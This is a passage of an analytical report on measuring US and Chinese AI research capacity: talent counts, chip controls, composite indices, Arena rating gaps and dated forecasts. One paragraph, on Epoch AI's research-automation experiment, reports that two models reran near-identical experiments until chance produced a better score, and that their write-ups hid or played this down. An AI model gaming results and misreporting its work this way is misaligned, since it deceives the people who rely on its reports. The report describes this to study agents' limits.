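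Later papers have refined the theory more than the numerical estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing power that companies use for experiments, for training, and for running AI models that help with research, and explains how a shortage of any of these, or of people or data, could slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks and assumes, rather than estimates, an elasticity between 0 and 1 among them. Neither paper shows which case applies to a particular country.

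### What heads of Chinese laboratories have said

Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that the best Chinese teams needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign teams to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

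Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI could put a great deal of computing power into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. If other Chinese companies are in the same position, China's share of the world's AI chips overstates its share of the chips used for research. In May 2025, however, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that his company had enough high-end chips to train a few more generations of models.

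All three had an audience in mind. Lau was reassuring shareholders, and a laboratory that trails its rivals has an incentive to blame its chips rather than its staff. Still, Liang and Lin were publicly admitting a weakness, which is more credible than a boast. Like the CSET answers, their statements are evidence that chips are scarce at the margin, but they can't be used to estimate an elasticity.

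Liang's estimate points to one way researchers can substitute for chips. A team that halves the computing power needed for a given result helps its country as much as doubling its chips would. DeepSeek's later models were cheap to train for their quality, which suggests that its researchers closed some of the gap he described. This advantage is hard to keep, though, because DeepSeek publishes its methods, and a rival with ten times the chips can use them too.

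### Research labour that runs on chips

The formula treats researchers and chips as separate inputs. They have become harder to separate since AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code and running experiments, began to do research work. When a company runs an agent, it uses chips to supply labour.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. In November OpenAI published a sequel, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. A newsletter's summary of the sequel, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), gives an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher a day. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400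 worth of agents a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The October rate comes to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The growth is consistent with Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

Agent runtime doesn't measure how much work gets done, and OpenAI's success rates are uneven. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed three quarters of the tasks that involved complex code for running models. The September report found that over half of the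 successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed human intervention at least once.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also published in September 2026, estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is full autonomy. No kind of work reached level 5, but more than 90 percent was at least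 a collaboration between people and AI.

The scale comes from Epoch AI. OpenAI also used Epoch's list of research tasks, so OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually publish comparable figures. Anthropic's figure currently relies on Claude to assess Claude, and nobody outside the company can reproduce it.

If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and agents took over 26 percent of the work so completely that people spent no time on it, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or 1.35 times, as much research. According to The Rundown AI, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The two figures can both be right, because people also work faster on tasks that AI only assists with, and because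 research needn't use its tasks in fixed proportions. However, METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The limits of agents as researchers

Agents do much worse when nobody tells them what to try. In an experiment reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch adjusted for that. Fable's method didn't help at all.

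Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid this or played it down. A person therefore has to check all of an agent's results, which uses up some of the labour the agent was meant to save.

The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still didn't fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. The result comes from a single task, so it can't give a rate for research in general.

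Another small study had a similar result for ideas, but not for execution. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and its human authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected the work in both cases.

This kind of evidence goes out of date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Researchers OpenAI interviewed said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that its coding agent had helped generate key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

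### Whether headcounts will mean more or less

The argument that headcounts will lose meaning assumes that AI agents will do much of the research work. Suppose the country with a tenth of the chips and twice the researchers has 2,000 researchers, and its rival has 1,000. If the rival runs 5.7 agents per researcher and the country's chips allow it a tenth as many agents in total, the rival has 5,700 agents and the country has 570. If an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, the rival has 6,700 units of research labour and the country has 2,570, over 60 percent less. The country has more research labour than its rival only if an agent's workday is worth less than about a fifth of a person's.

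With that new ratio of labour, the production function gives outputs of 0.16, 0.20 and 0.22 at elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2, instead of 0.19, 0.45 and 0.75. The elasticity now hardly matters because the country is short of both inputs. Researchers at OpenAI also seem to value agents highly. The median respondent in a company survey of 101 people would have given up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical and OpenAI sells agents, but the answer implies that 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without.

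The opposite argument is that more agents make researchers more valuable, as long as only people can choose directions and check results. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks. It also found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced.

The task model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* helps to show when each case holds. Let agents be able to do a share s of research tasks, with Z agent workdays available for them, while L human workdays cover the rest. At an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, research output is

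1/(s²/Z + (1 − s)²/L),

as long as people have no time to spare after the tasks that only they can do. If they do have time to spare, they help the agents, and output is simply Z + L. The table uses 100 human workdays. Its first row combines OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays per researcher with Anthropic's 26 percent, a rough mixture of two companies' measures.

| Agent workdays (Z) | Share of tasks agents can do (s) | Gain from doubling researchers | Gain from doubling agents |
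|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | 26% | 96% | 1% |
| 570 | 50% | 74% | 8% |
| 5,700 | 50% | 97% | 1% |
| 570 | 95% | 15% | 85% |

Headcounts matter more when there are more agents with the same abilities, because people become scarcer, and less when agents can do a wider range of tasks, because people become easier to replace. The second effect takes over when s exceeds Z/(Z + L), the agents' share of all workdays, which is 85 percent with 570 agent workdays. Anthropic's 26 percent is far below that threshold, but it was under 1 percent six months earlier.

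The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and running agents leaves fewer chips for them. If research needs near-frontier experiments in fixed proportion to labour, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, a laboratory short of chips gains little from more people or agents.

Even if researchers stay scarce, a count of everyone who has written a conference paper may not identify the ones who matter most. Much of a junior researcher's work, such as writing code, watching training runs and fixing broken experiments, is what AI agents already do best, while people still mostly choose what to pursue. A headcount for the late 2020s would need to separate those who direct research from those who carry it out and give the computing power available to each, but the conference trackers record neither.

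## National rankings and whether the indicators forecast who leads

Each count of researchers, papers or chips covers only part of research capacity, so several organisations combine many of them into one score and rank countries by it. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, was among the first to call for systematic tracking of AI, in 2017, according to Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025). Such a ranking can settle who leads only if the order stays much the same under reasonable changes of method, and it can support a forecast only if high scores have been followed by success in the past.

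### How a composite ranking works

The makers of an index choose indicators, rescale them so that they can add papers to dollars, give each one a weight, and add up the results. The usual way to rescale a value x is

(x − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest values among the countries in the index. The top country gets 1 and the bottom country gets 0. The table has three invented countries, with the rescaled values in brackets.

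| Country | AI papers | Strong models | Private investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 (1.0) | 20 (0.4) | $30 billion (0.2) |
| B | 20,000 (0.2) | 50 (1.0) | $110 billion (1.0) |
| C | 10,000 (0) | 0 (0) | $10 billion (0) |

With equal weights, A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.73. If papers get 50 percent of the weight and the other two indicators get 25 percent each, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.60. A overtakes B when the weight on papers passes about 47 percent, and the data can't show whether the right weight is above or below that.

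The choice of countries also affects the ranking. Suppose a country D joins the index with 200,000 papers but no strong models and only $10 billion of investment. The highest paper count is now 200,000, so A's rescaled value for papers drops from 1.0 to 0.26 and B's from 0.2 to 0.05. With half the weight on papers, A now scores 0.28 and B scores 0.53, so B overtakes A although neither country's figures have changed.

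Adding up the indicators also assumes that a country can make up for any shortage with more of something else. In the production function for researchers and chips, a weighted sum is the case r = 1, where the elasticity of substitution is infinite. A country with no chips could then match its rival by writing enough papers. Every index that adds its indicators relies on this assumption, though almost nobody believes it about AI research. Tran objects on similar grounds to any score that lets technical capability stand in for public accountability.

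### Two indices and their weights

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), published by Stanford HAI, is the best-known composite ranking. It ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, or "pillars". The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers AI as one of five technologies and scores 25 countries on eight AI pillars. The table regroups both sets of weights by what the indicators count.

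| What the index counts | Stanford | Belfer |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and citations | 17.6% | 20% |
| AI models, by number or performance | 7.3% | 25% |
| Investment and new companies | 15.2% | 20% |
| Supercomputers | 8.8% | 15% |
| Internet access or speed | 3.7% | 15% |
| LinkedIn measures of AI workers | 10.5% | 0 |
| Laws, strategies, summits and public opinion | 17.1% | 5% |
| Patents, software projects, degree courses and chip exports | 19.7% | 0 |

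The pillar names can mislead. Belfer's "human capital" is a count of AI publications, and its "computing power" is a count of ranked supercomputers, which leaves out most of the private clusters where companies train models. Its "data" pillar combines the number of internet users with broadband subscriptions per head. So Rosenbach and colleagues' finding that China leads in human capital and data means that it publishes the most AI papers and has many people online. They acknowledge that papers are an imperfect proxy for people and that supercomputer rankings overlook AI-specific computing capacity.

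Four senior members of Stanford's own team each scored every pillar and indicator from 0 to 10, and the tool bases its weights on the median scores. The team also marked down pillars with patchy data, including education, which it considered important. A low weight may therefore mean that a pillar matters little or that its data are poor. Some of the resulting weights are odd. Internet speed counts for slightly more than the number of notable AI models, at about 3.7 percent each, and having a national AI strategy counts for 4.4 percent.

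Gaps in the data also affect the scores. Fattorini and colleagues replace a missing value with the median of all countries. LinkedIn supplied no figures for mainland China in the 2026 survey. If the tool lacked them too, about a tenth of China's score came from these medians. Rosenbach and colleagues instead estimate missing values from national income, income per head and population. They report that many of their indicators correlate strongly with income per head, and they interpret this as a real link between wealth and technology. Some of that correlation will come from using income to fill the gaps.

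A pillar with a small weight can still supply a large share of a country's score. To explain their method, Rosenbach and colleagues invent a country that scores 0.54 for taking part in summits and international initiatives and 0.07 or less for everything else. The summits pillar has a weight of 2.5 percent but supplies 1.35 of the country's 6.1 points, or 22 percent. This happens because the United States and China are so far ahead on papers, models and money that most other countries score close to zero on them. The ranks of small countries then depend largely on what they can score well on, such as attending summits.

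### Whether the rankings survive changes

In Stanford's ranking for 2023, the United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17. The United States also came first in all three sub-indices (innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement), so its lead is hard to overturn by changing the weights on these broad categories. Putting China first requires changing the weights on individual indicators, with most of the weight on papers and patents.

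Further down the table, Britain came third with 27.21 and Singapore tenth with 18.15. Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight adjustments to the weights can move countries several places in this part of the ranking. They provide sliders for changing the weights and say they may later add a tool for testing other ways of filling gaps in the data. Belfer's dashboard also has adjustable weights, but its method annex reports no sensitivity test.

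Stanford's revisions to its Global AI Vibrancy Tool changed countries' rankings for a year that had already ended. The first release ranked Britain third and India fourth for 2023. A year later, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) changed the coverage and used fewer indicators. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025) reports that the new release ranked Britain sixth and India seventh for 2023, three places lower for each. The article celebrates India's rise from seventh to third in 2024, but the revision alone had moved India almost as far.

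The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index averages four dimensions with equal weights. To test the index, the IMF recalculated it with principal component analysis, which derives weights from how the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. This supports the choice of weights but is little evidence that the index is valid, because indicators that all rise with national wealth would give nearly the same ranking under any weights.

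The newest of these composites, the OECD.AI Index, covers 38 countries but not China, so it can't show whether the United States leads China. OECD (2026) published it to measure national AI capabilities and track how far governments have carried out the organisation's recommendation on AI. The OECD warns that the index is "not intended as a country ranking". Adding China could also change the order of the other countries, as adding D changed the order of A and B.

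Indices that claim to measure much the same thing often disagree. Levy Yeyati (2025) shows that the leading indices of AI readiness diverge and argues that they put Latin America at a disadvantage by rewarding formal strategies and patents over the practical use of AI. The largest disagreement is over which country leads. For 2020 to 2024, ASPI's tracker of highly cited papers put China ahead in 66 of 74 technologies, while Belfer's 2025 index put the United States ahead in all five of its sectors. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *US still ahead of China in tech race* attributes the difference mainly to public and private funding, which Belfer weights considerably and the trackers of research output leave out.

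### The 2.7 percent gap

Whether an indicator forecasts which country will lead depends on what counts as leading. Commentators mostly define leading as having the best model, and they most often cite the best American model's lead of only 2.7 percent over the best Chinese one in March 2026.

Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503, about 2.7% higher than the 1,464 for Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

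That division has no meaning, because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model without changing any prediction, and the gap would become 1.6 percent. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would be 8.4 percent. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If it is d points, the higher-rated model should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 39-point lead means people preferred the American model about 56 percent of the time and the Chinese one about 44 percent, counting a tie as half a win for each.

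The Next Web sets the 2.7 percent beside a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but the earlier figures are score differences on other benchmarks, so the two can't be compared. Arena's own scores give a fairer comparison. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A difference of 300 points means that GPT-4 would have won about 85 percent of the time. The fall in the win rate from at least 85 to 56 percent is very large, and easier to interpret than the percentages in the headlines.

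Arena probably still overstates how much of the gap has closed. Its voters bring their own questions, many of which are easy for any good model. When both models answer well, votes depend on tone and layout, and the win rate moves towards 50 percent even if one model is much better at hard problems.

### The gap in months

Measuring the gap in time avoids this problem. An analyst finds the date when an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model and counts the months since. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that by mid-2026 independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. It cites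 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The Arena ratings give nearly the same result. The top American rating rose by about 200 points between May 2023 and March 2026, or about 6 points a month, so 39 points is between six and seven months of progress at that pace. This is only a rough check, because Arena has adjusted its ratings and progress was not steady.

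Measuring the lag in months has its own weaknesses. It compares only released models, so it misses any lead a company has in models it hasn't released. A six-month lag also represents twice as large a gap in ability if models improve twice as fast, so China could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. Even so, the estimates agree that the best American models were still ahead in mid-2026, when China had more authors at NeurIPS and more highly cited papers.

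### Notable models by country

Counting notable models is another way to measure the outcome. Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or attracted many citations. Using this list, Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong.

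Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, so its counts for past years rise, which has already misled reporters. The Next Web wrote that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before and that America's had grown. The apparent doubling came from comparing a new count with an out-of-date one. On the updated figures, Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region in 2025.

A few companies also account for much of the national totals. OpenAI released 19 of the 50 American models and Alibaba 11 of the 30 Chinese ones, so if either released fewer versions, its country's figure could fall by a fifth or more. LG AI Research released four of South Korea's five. Britain is credited with only one model, even though DeepMind has its headquarters there. If half of the 12 models credited to Google in 2025 also counted as British, Britain would have seven and rank third in the world.

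### A check across countries

If researchers determine which countries lead in AI, countries with more top-tier authors should produce more notable models. The table lists the number of NeurIPS 2025 papers by the first author's country alongside the number of notable models from the same year.

| Country | First-author papers, NeurIPS 2025 | Notable models, 2025 | Models per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
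| China | 2,152 | 30 | 1.4 |
| United States | 1,810 | 50 | 2.8 |
| South Korea | 244 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Britain | 230 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Germany | 210 | none listed | 0 |

Germany's figure is probably a true zero, because Stanford HAI counts two models for all of Europe, and Britain and France account for both.

The two columns have a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. They rank the countries in the same order, except that China and the United States swap places. If models and papers were unrelated, an order at least this similar would turn up in only 5 of the 120 possible arrangements of five countries, or about 4 percent of the time.

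The link between paper counts and model counts across these five countries comes almost entirely from the gap between two very large countries and three smaller ones. Any measure of size would produce it. National income would correctly put the United States ahead of China, though it would wrongly put Germany third. Paper counts put China ahead, although the United States has more models. Among the three smaller countries, the number of papers ranges only from 210 to 244, too little to explain why South Korea has five models and Germany none. Five cases can show that a country with a few hundred papers is unlikely to rival one with two thousand, but not that an extra thousand papers would bring a country more models.

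Both columns describe the same year, so the table doesn't test a forecast either. A test needs author data from an earlier year than the model data. At NeurIPS 2022, 27 percent of top-tier authors worked in China and 46 percent in the United States, a ratio of 0.59. Three years later, China released 30 notable models and the United States released 50, a ratio of 0.60. The previous pair fits less well, with a ratio of about 0.18 for authors in 2019 and 0.25 for models in 2023, when Fattorini and colleagues counted 15 Chinese models and 61 American ones. With only two pairs, and freedom to choose a gap of three years or four, an analyst can find a good match by luck. If models do follow authors by three years, Carnegie's ratio of 1.19 for NeurIPS 2025 implies that China will release about 54 of every 100 notable models that the two countries produce in 2028.

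The composite indices can't replace the paper count in this test. Belfer gives a quarter of its weight to the number and accuracy of a country's models, and Stanford also counts models, so a high score in either would correlate with good models partly because good models raise the score.

### Dated forecasts and how they turned out

In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, published in March 2019, Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI extrapolated citation trends. They predicted that China would pass the United States in the most cited 50% of AI papers that year, the most cited 10% in 2020 and the most cited 1% by 2025.

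The forecast for the most-cited tenth of papers came true, at most a year late. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier later counted 70 percent more Chinese than American papers in that group for 2021. The forecast for the top hundredth is harder to judge. Stanford HAI's top 100 for 2024 still had the United States slightly ahead, but that is a far smaller group than the top hundredth, and papers from 2025 need more time to collect citations.

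Cady and Etzioni's forecast was therefore good, but it used past citations to predict only future citations. Anyone who read the article as a forecast about AI in general would have expected China to have the better models by the early 2020s, but at that time GPT-4 outperformed the best Chinese model by a wide margin.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, made a broader forecast in its final report of March 2021. It warned that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade, by 2031, if current trends did not change. That condition makes the forecast nearly impossible to score. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 in order to change the trend. If China is still behind in 2031, the commission may have been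 wrong, or the government may have changed the trend by acting on its warning.

The commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In May 2024 he said that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI, and Business Insider reported his four reasons why China couldn't catch up. His estimate was too high even then, since the largest lag Epoch AI has found since 2023 was 14 months. He had worried about China's talent in 2021 but was reassured by its disadvantages three years later, which suggests how much a forecast depends on the indicators the forecaster considers.

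ASPI's claim that highly cited papers are a lead indicator of later capability, as The Strategist puts it, is also a forecast, but it can't be proved wrong until ASPI says what a lead in machine learning papers should produce and by when.

The Economist extrapolated the trend at NeurIPS and projected that by 2028 two top researchers would be working in China for each one in the United States. In Carnegie's figures, the share working in China rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, and the American share fell by 12. If those changes continued at the same rate for another three years, the shares would be 55 and 22 percent, or 2.5 to one, so The Economist's projection allows for some slowing. Checking the forecast will require the same method and, preferably, data from more than one conference, in case the 2026 sanctions dispute keeps Chinese researchers away from NeurIPS.

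### Whether anything foresaw DeepSeek

DeepSeek was the clearest recent surprise. Prabhakar and colleagues date its V3 model to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025, and report that V3's main training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time. That is about 2,000 chips running for eight weeks, a modest amount for a model of its quality. R1 briefly matched the top American model on Arena in February 2025.

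By contrast, Stanford's composite index showed a strong US lead. In November 2024, two months before R1, Fattorini and colleagues reported that the United States had strengthened its lead since 2018 and scored nearly twice as high as China. In the next release, which covered 2024, when Chinese companies were catching up, the scores were 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China. The gap had grown from 30 points to 42, though changes in the indicators may account for some of that.

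Money explains much of the difference. American private investment in AI was 8.7 times China's in 2023 and 23 times China's in 2025, when it reached $285.9 billion. Over those two years, the best Chinese models came much closer to the American ones. The ratios are probably too high, because Chinese government funds also invest in AI and the databases miss most of them. But Rosenbach and colleagues put the total from these funds at only $2.16 billion for 2023, and adding that to Stanford's figure for China would lower that year's ratio to 6.8. On this evidence, a growing lead in private investment did not forecast a growing lead in models, at least over two years.

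The indices also lag behind events. Stanford's November 2024 ranking used data for 2023, as did most of Belfer's June 2025 ranking. In the Belfer report, Rosenbach and colleagues state that their index does not account for shorter-term developments. They write in the text that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 had shown the American lead to be more vulnerable than people had assumed, but the scores could not reflect this because the data predated both models.

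Talent data gave a better forecast, though a limited one. MacroPolo had already shown that the share of top-tier authors working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, so a reader could reasonably have expected Chinese laboratories to improve soon. The data did not show when or by how much they would improve, or that the improvement would come from a company with a couple of hundred authors instead of from Baidu or Tencent. Looking directly at the models worked best. In July 2024, two New York Times reporters looked at China's open-source models and wrote that the country was closing the gap, in an article that Fattorini and colleagues cite.

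### Other reasons for the catch-up

Even where an indicator and an outcome moved together, something else may have caused the outcome. The number of researchers based in China grew while Chinese models improved, and Fortune and The Next Web both presented the shrinking Arena gap alongside the falling number of researchers moving to the United States. By Zeki's figures, net migration to the United States peaked in 2022 and fell most steeply in 2025. Most of the Arena gap had closed by February 2025, so the steepest fall came too late to explain much of the narrowing. The growth in the number of researchers trained and employed in China is a more plausible cause, since it began earlier and most of DeepSeek's authors are among them.

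The most awkward rival explanation is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can send a leading model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. This costs far less than discovering how to get such answers in the first place. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models in this way. DeepSeek's researchers have denied deliberately distilling them for R1, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

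If Chinese models got most of their ability from distillation, meaning training on the outputs of American models, their quality partly reflects American research. An analyst who used them to test whether Chinese paper counts forecast frontier capability would then credit the papers with results that came from elsewhere. Distillation would also explain a persistent lag, because a company that learns mainly from a rival's outputs tends to trail that rival. Every estimate since 2023 has found such a lag. But a country with equally good researchers and fewer chips would also lag, so the lag alone can't show whether the cause is distillation or having fewer chips.

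Comparison with other countries suggests that distillation doesn't fully explain how close China has come to the frontier. Companies in Britain, Germany and South Korea could also buy access to American models, and more easily than companies in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer its service, but none of those countries has come as close. Turning a rival's outputs into a strong model evidently takes skilled researchers and a lot of computing power, though companies in allied countries may also have been more careful about OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using outputs to build competing models.

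The main advance in DeepSeek's R1 was learning to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI's o1 had first done publicly four months earlier. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not have copied it directly from the outputs. DeepSeek's researchers published a method that used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and others reproduced parts of it. They did have the advantage of knowing that such a model was possible.

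Published papers and open models give all followers a similar advantage. Access is tightening, which may soon make it clearer how much this matters. The Next Web reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 percent on Arena in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. That means the closed model's share of wins rose from about 51 to about 57 percent. If Chinese laboratories have relied mostly on distillation and borrowed methods, their lag should grow as American companies hide more of their models' reasoning and block suspicious accounts. If the lag stays at three to eight months or shrinks, China's own researchers are the more likely reason it has kept up, and counts of those researchers would be more trustworthy as a forecast.

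## What the indicators can support in arguments about chips and visas

A talent figure can guide policy even if it doesn't predict which country will lead, as long as the policy would be the same anywhere within the figure's margin of error. American officials, executives and researchers have based four arguments on such figures, two about selling AI chips to China and two about foreign researchers in the United States.

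### The chip rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, relaxed them in January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS now reviews licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, adds that the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers and keep barred users from accessing the chips remotely.

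In May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips are going. Crowell & Moring (2026) traces the requirement to 2023 and explains that the rollback of a later rule had made it ambiguous. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained high-end processors through their operations in countries such as Malaysia. Before 19 November, a Chinese laboratory could also rent time on chips it wasn't allowed to import. Since then, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

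Congress may go further. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had backed a set of chip bills for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips, and the MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. The defence bill had not passed as of 4 December.

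BIS assigns a company to a country by its headquarters, but most talent trackers assign researchers by where they work. The chip rules therefore treat a Chinese company's laboratory in Singapore as Chinese, while most trackers count its researchers in Singapore's total.

### When an error changes a decision

Suppose a government would drop its chip controls if China had at least 30 percent of the world's top-tier AI researchers, because it thinks controls are futile against a country that strong. The Economist put China's share at 37 percent and Carnegie put it at 41 percent. Both are above the threshold, so the difference between them doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold were 39 percent, the government would keep the controls if it used The Economist's figure and drop them if it used Carnegie's.

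Applying this test requires a threshold. People who cite talent figures in the chip dispute almost never name one, because it depends on how well researchers can make up for missing chips.

### Huang's argument that controls can't work

Jensen Huang made his fullest case against the chip export controls in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that China has half of the world's AI researchers, and that they are its main advantage because most advances in AI have come from algorithms. He also said that abundant energy lets China make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Without Nvidia, he argued, Chinese developers build for Huawei's chips, and as their open models spread, other countries will come to prefer Chinese hardware. On this view, the controls give Huawei a market without holding China back. Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export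 controls a ‘failure’* (2025) quotes him as saying that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when it agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, accepted part of this. He backed the sales to bring American competition to Huawei's home market, but Tom's Hardware quoted him in June 2025 saying that the leading American chips should not go to China. According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), his colleague Sriram Krishnan argued that sales of older chips take revenue from companies like Huawei and so slow their progress.

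Huang's wording of the talent claim varies. Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that about half the world's AI researchers are in China. He told Patel that half of AI developers are in China, and also that most of the researchers in "all of these AI labs" are Chinese. The first claim is about where researchers work, the second about where software developers work, and the third about where researchers come from. The count by workplace is the relevant one for his argument, because a Chinese-born researcher in California works with American chips. By workplace, China had about two fifths of the top-tier authors at NeurIPS 2025 and perhaps more than half of all active researchers.

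Huang's figure of 50% could therefore be ten percentage points too high for top-tier researchers, but his argument would be no weaker at 40%, because he gives no reason why a country with 50% of the researchers could do without American chips and one with 40% couldn't.

The claim about algorithms matters more, and headcounts are not evidence for or against it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had already answered it in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that companies regularly find ways to get more from each chip and spend the savings on training better models. Better algorithms therefore don't make up for having fewer chips than a rival once the rival uses them too, and Chinese laboratories publish many of theirs.

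Huang's claim that China can simply use more chips depends on how many it can make. He told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions". David Feith, who testified in favour of controls in June 2026, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The think tank puts American production at 6.89 million. Both Huang and Feith could be right about Huawei, because counts of chips, like counts of researchers, mislead when the units are unequal. A million Huawei chips would match the estimate if each did 6 to 16 percent of the work of a B300.

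Huang's claim for 2026 would be wrong even if the estimate were far too low. If Huawei made five times the upper figure, it would still produce only about 12 percent as much computing power as the United States. Patel conceded that China might eventually out-manufacture everyone, but argued that the next few years were the ones that mattered.

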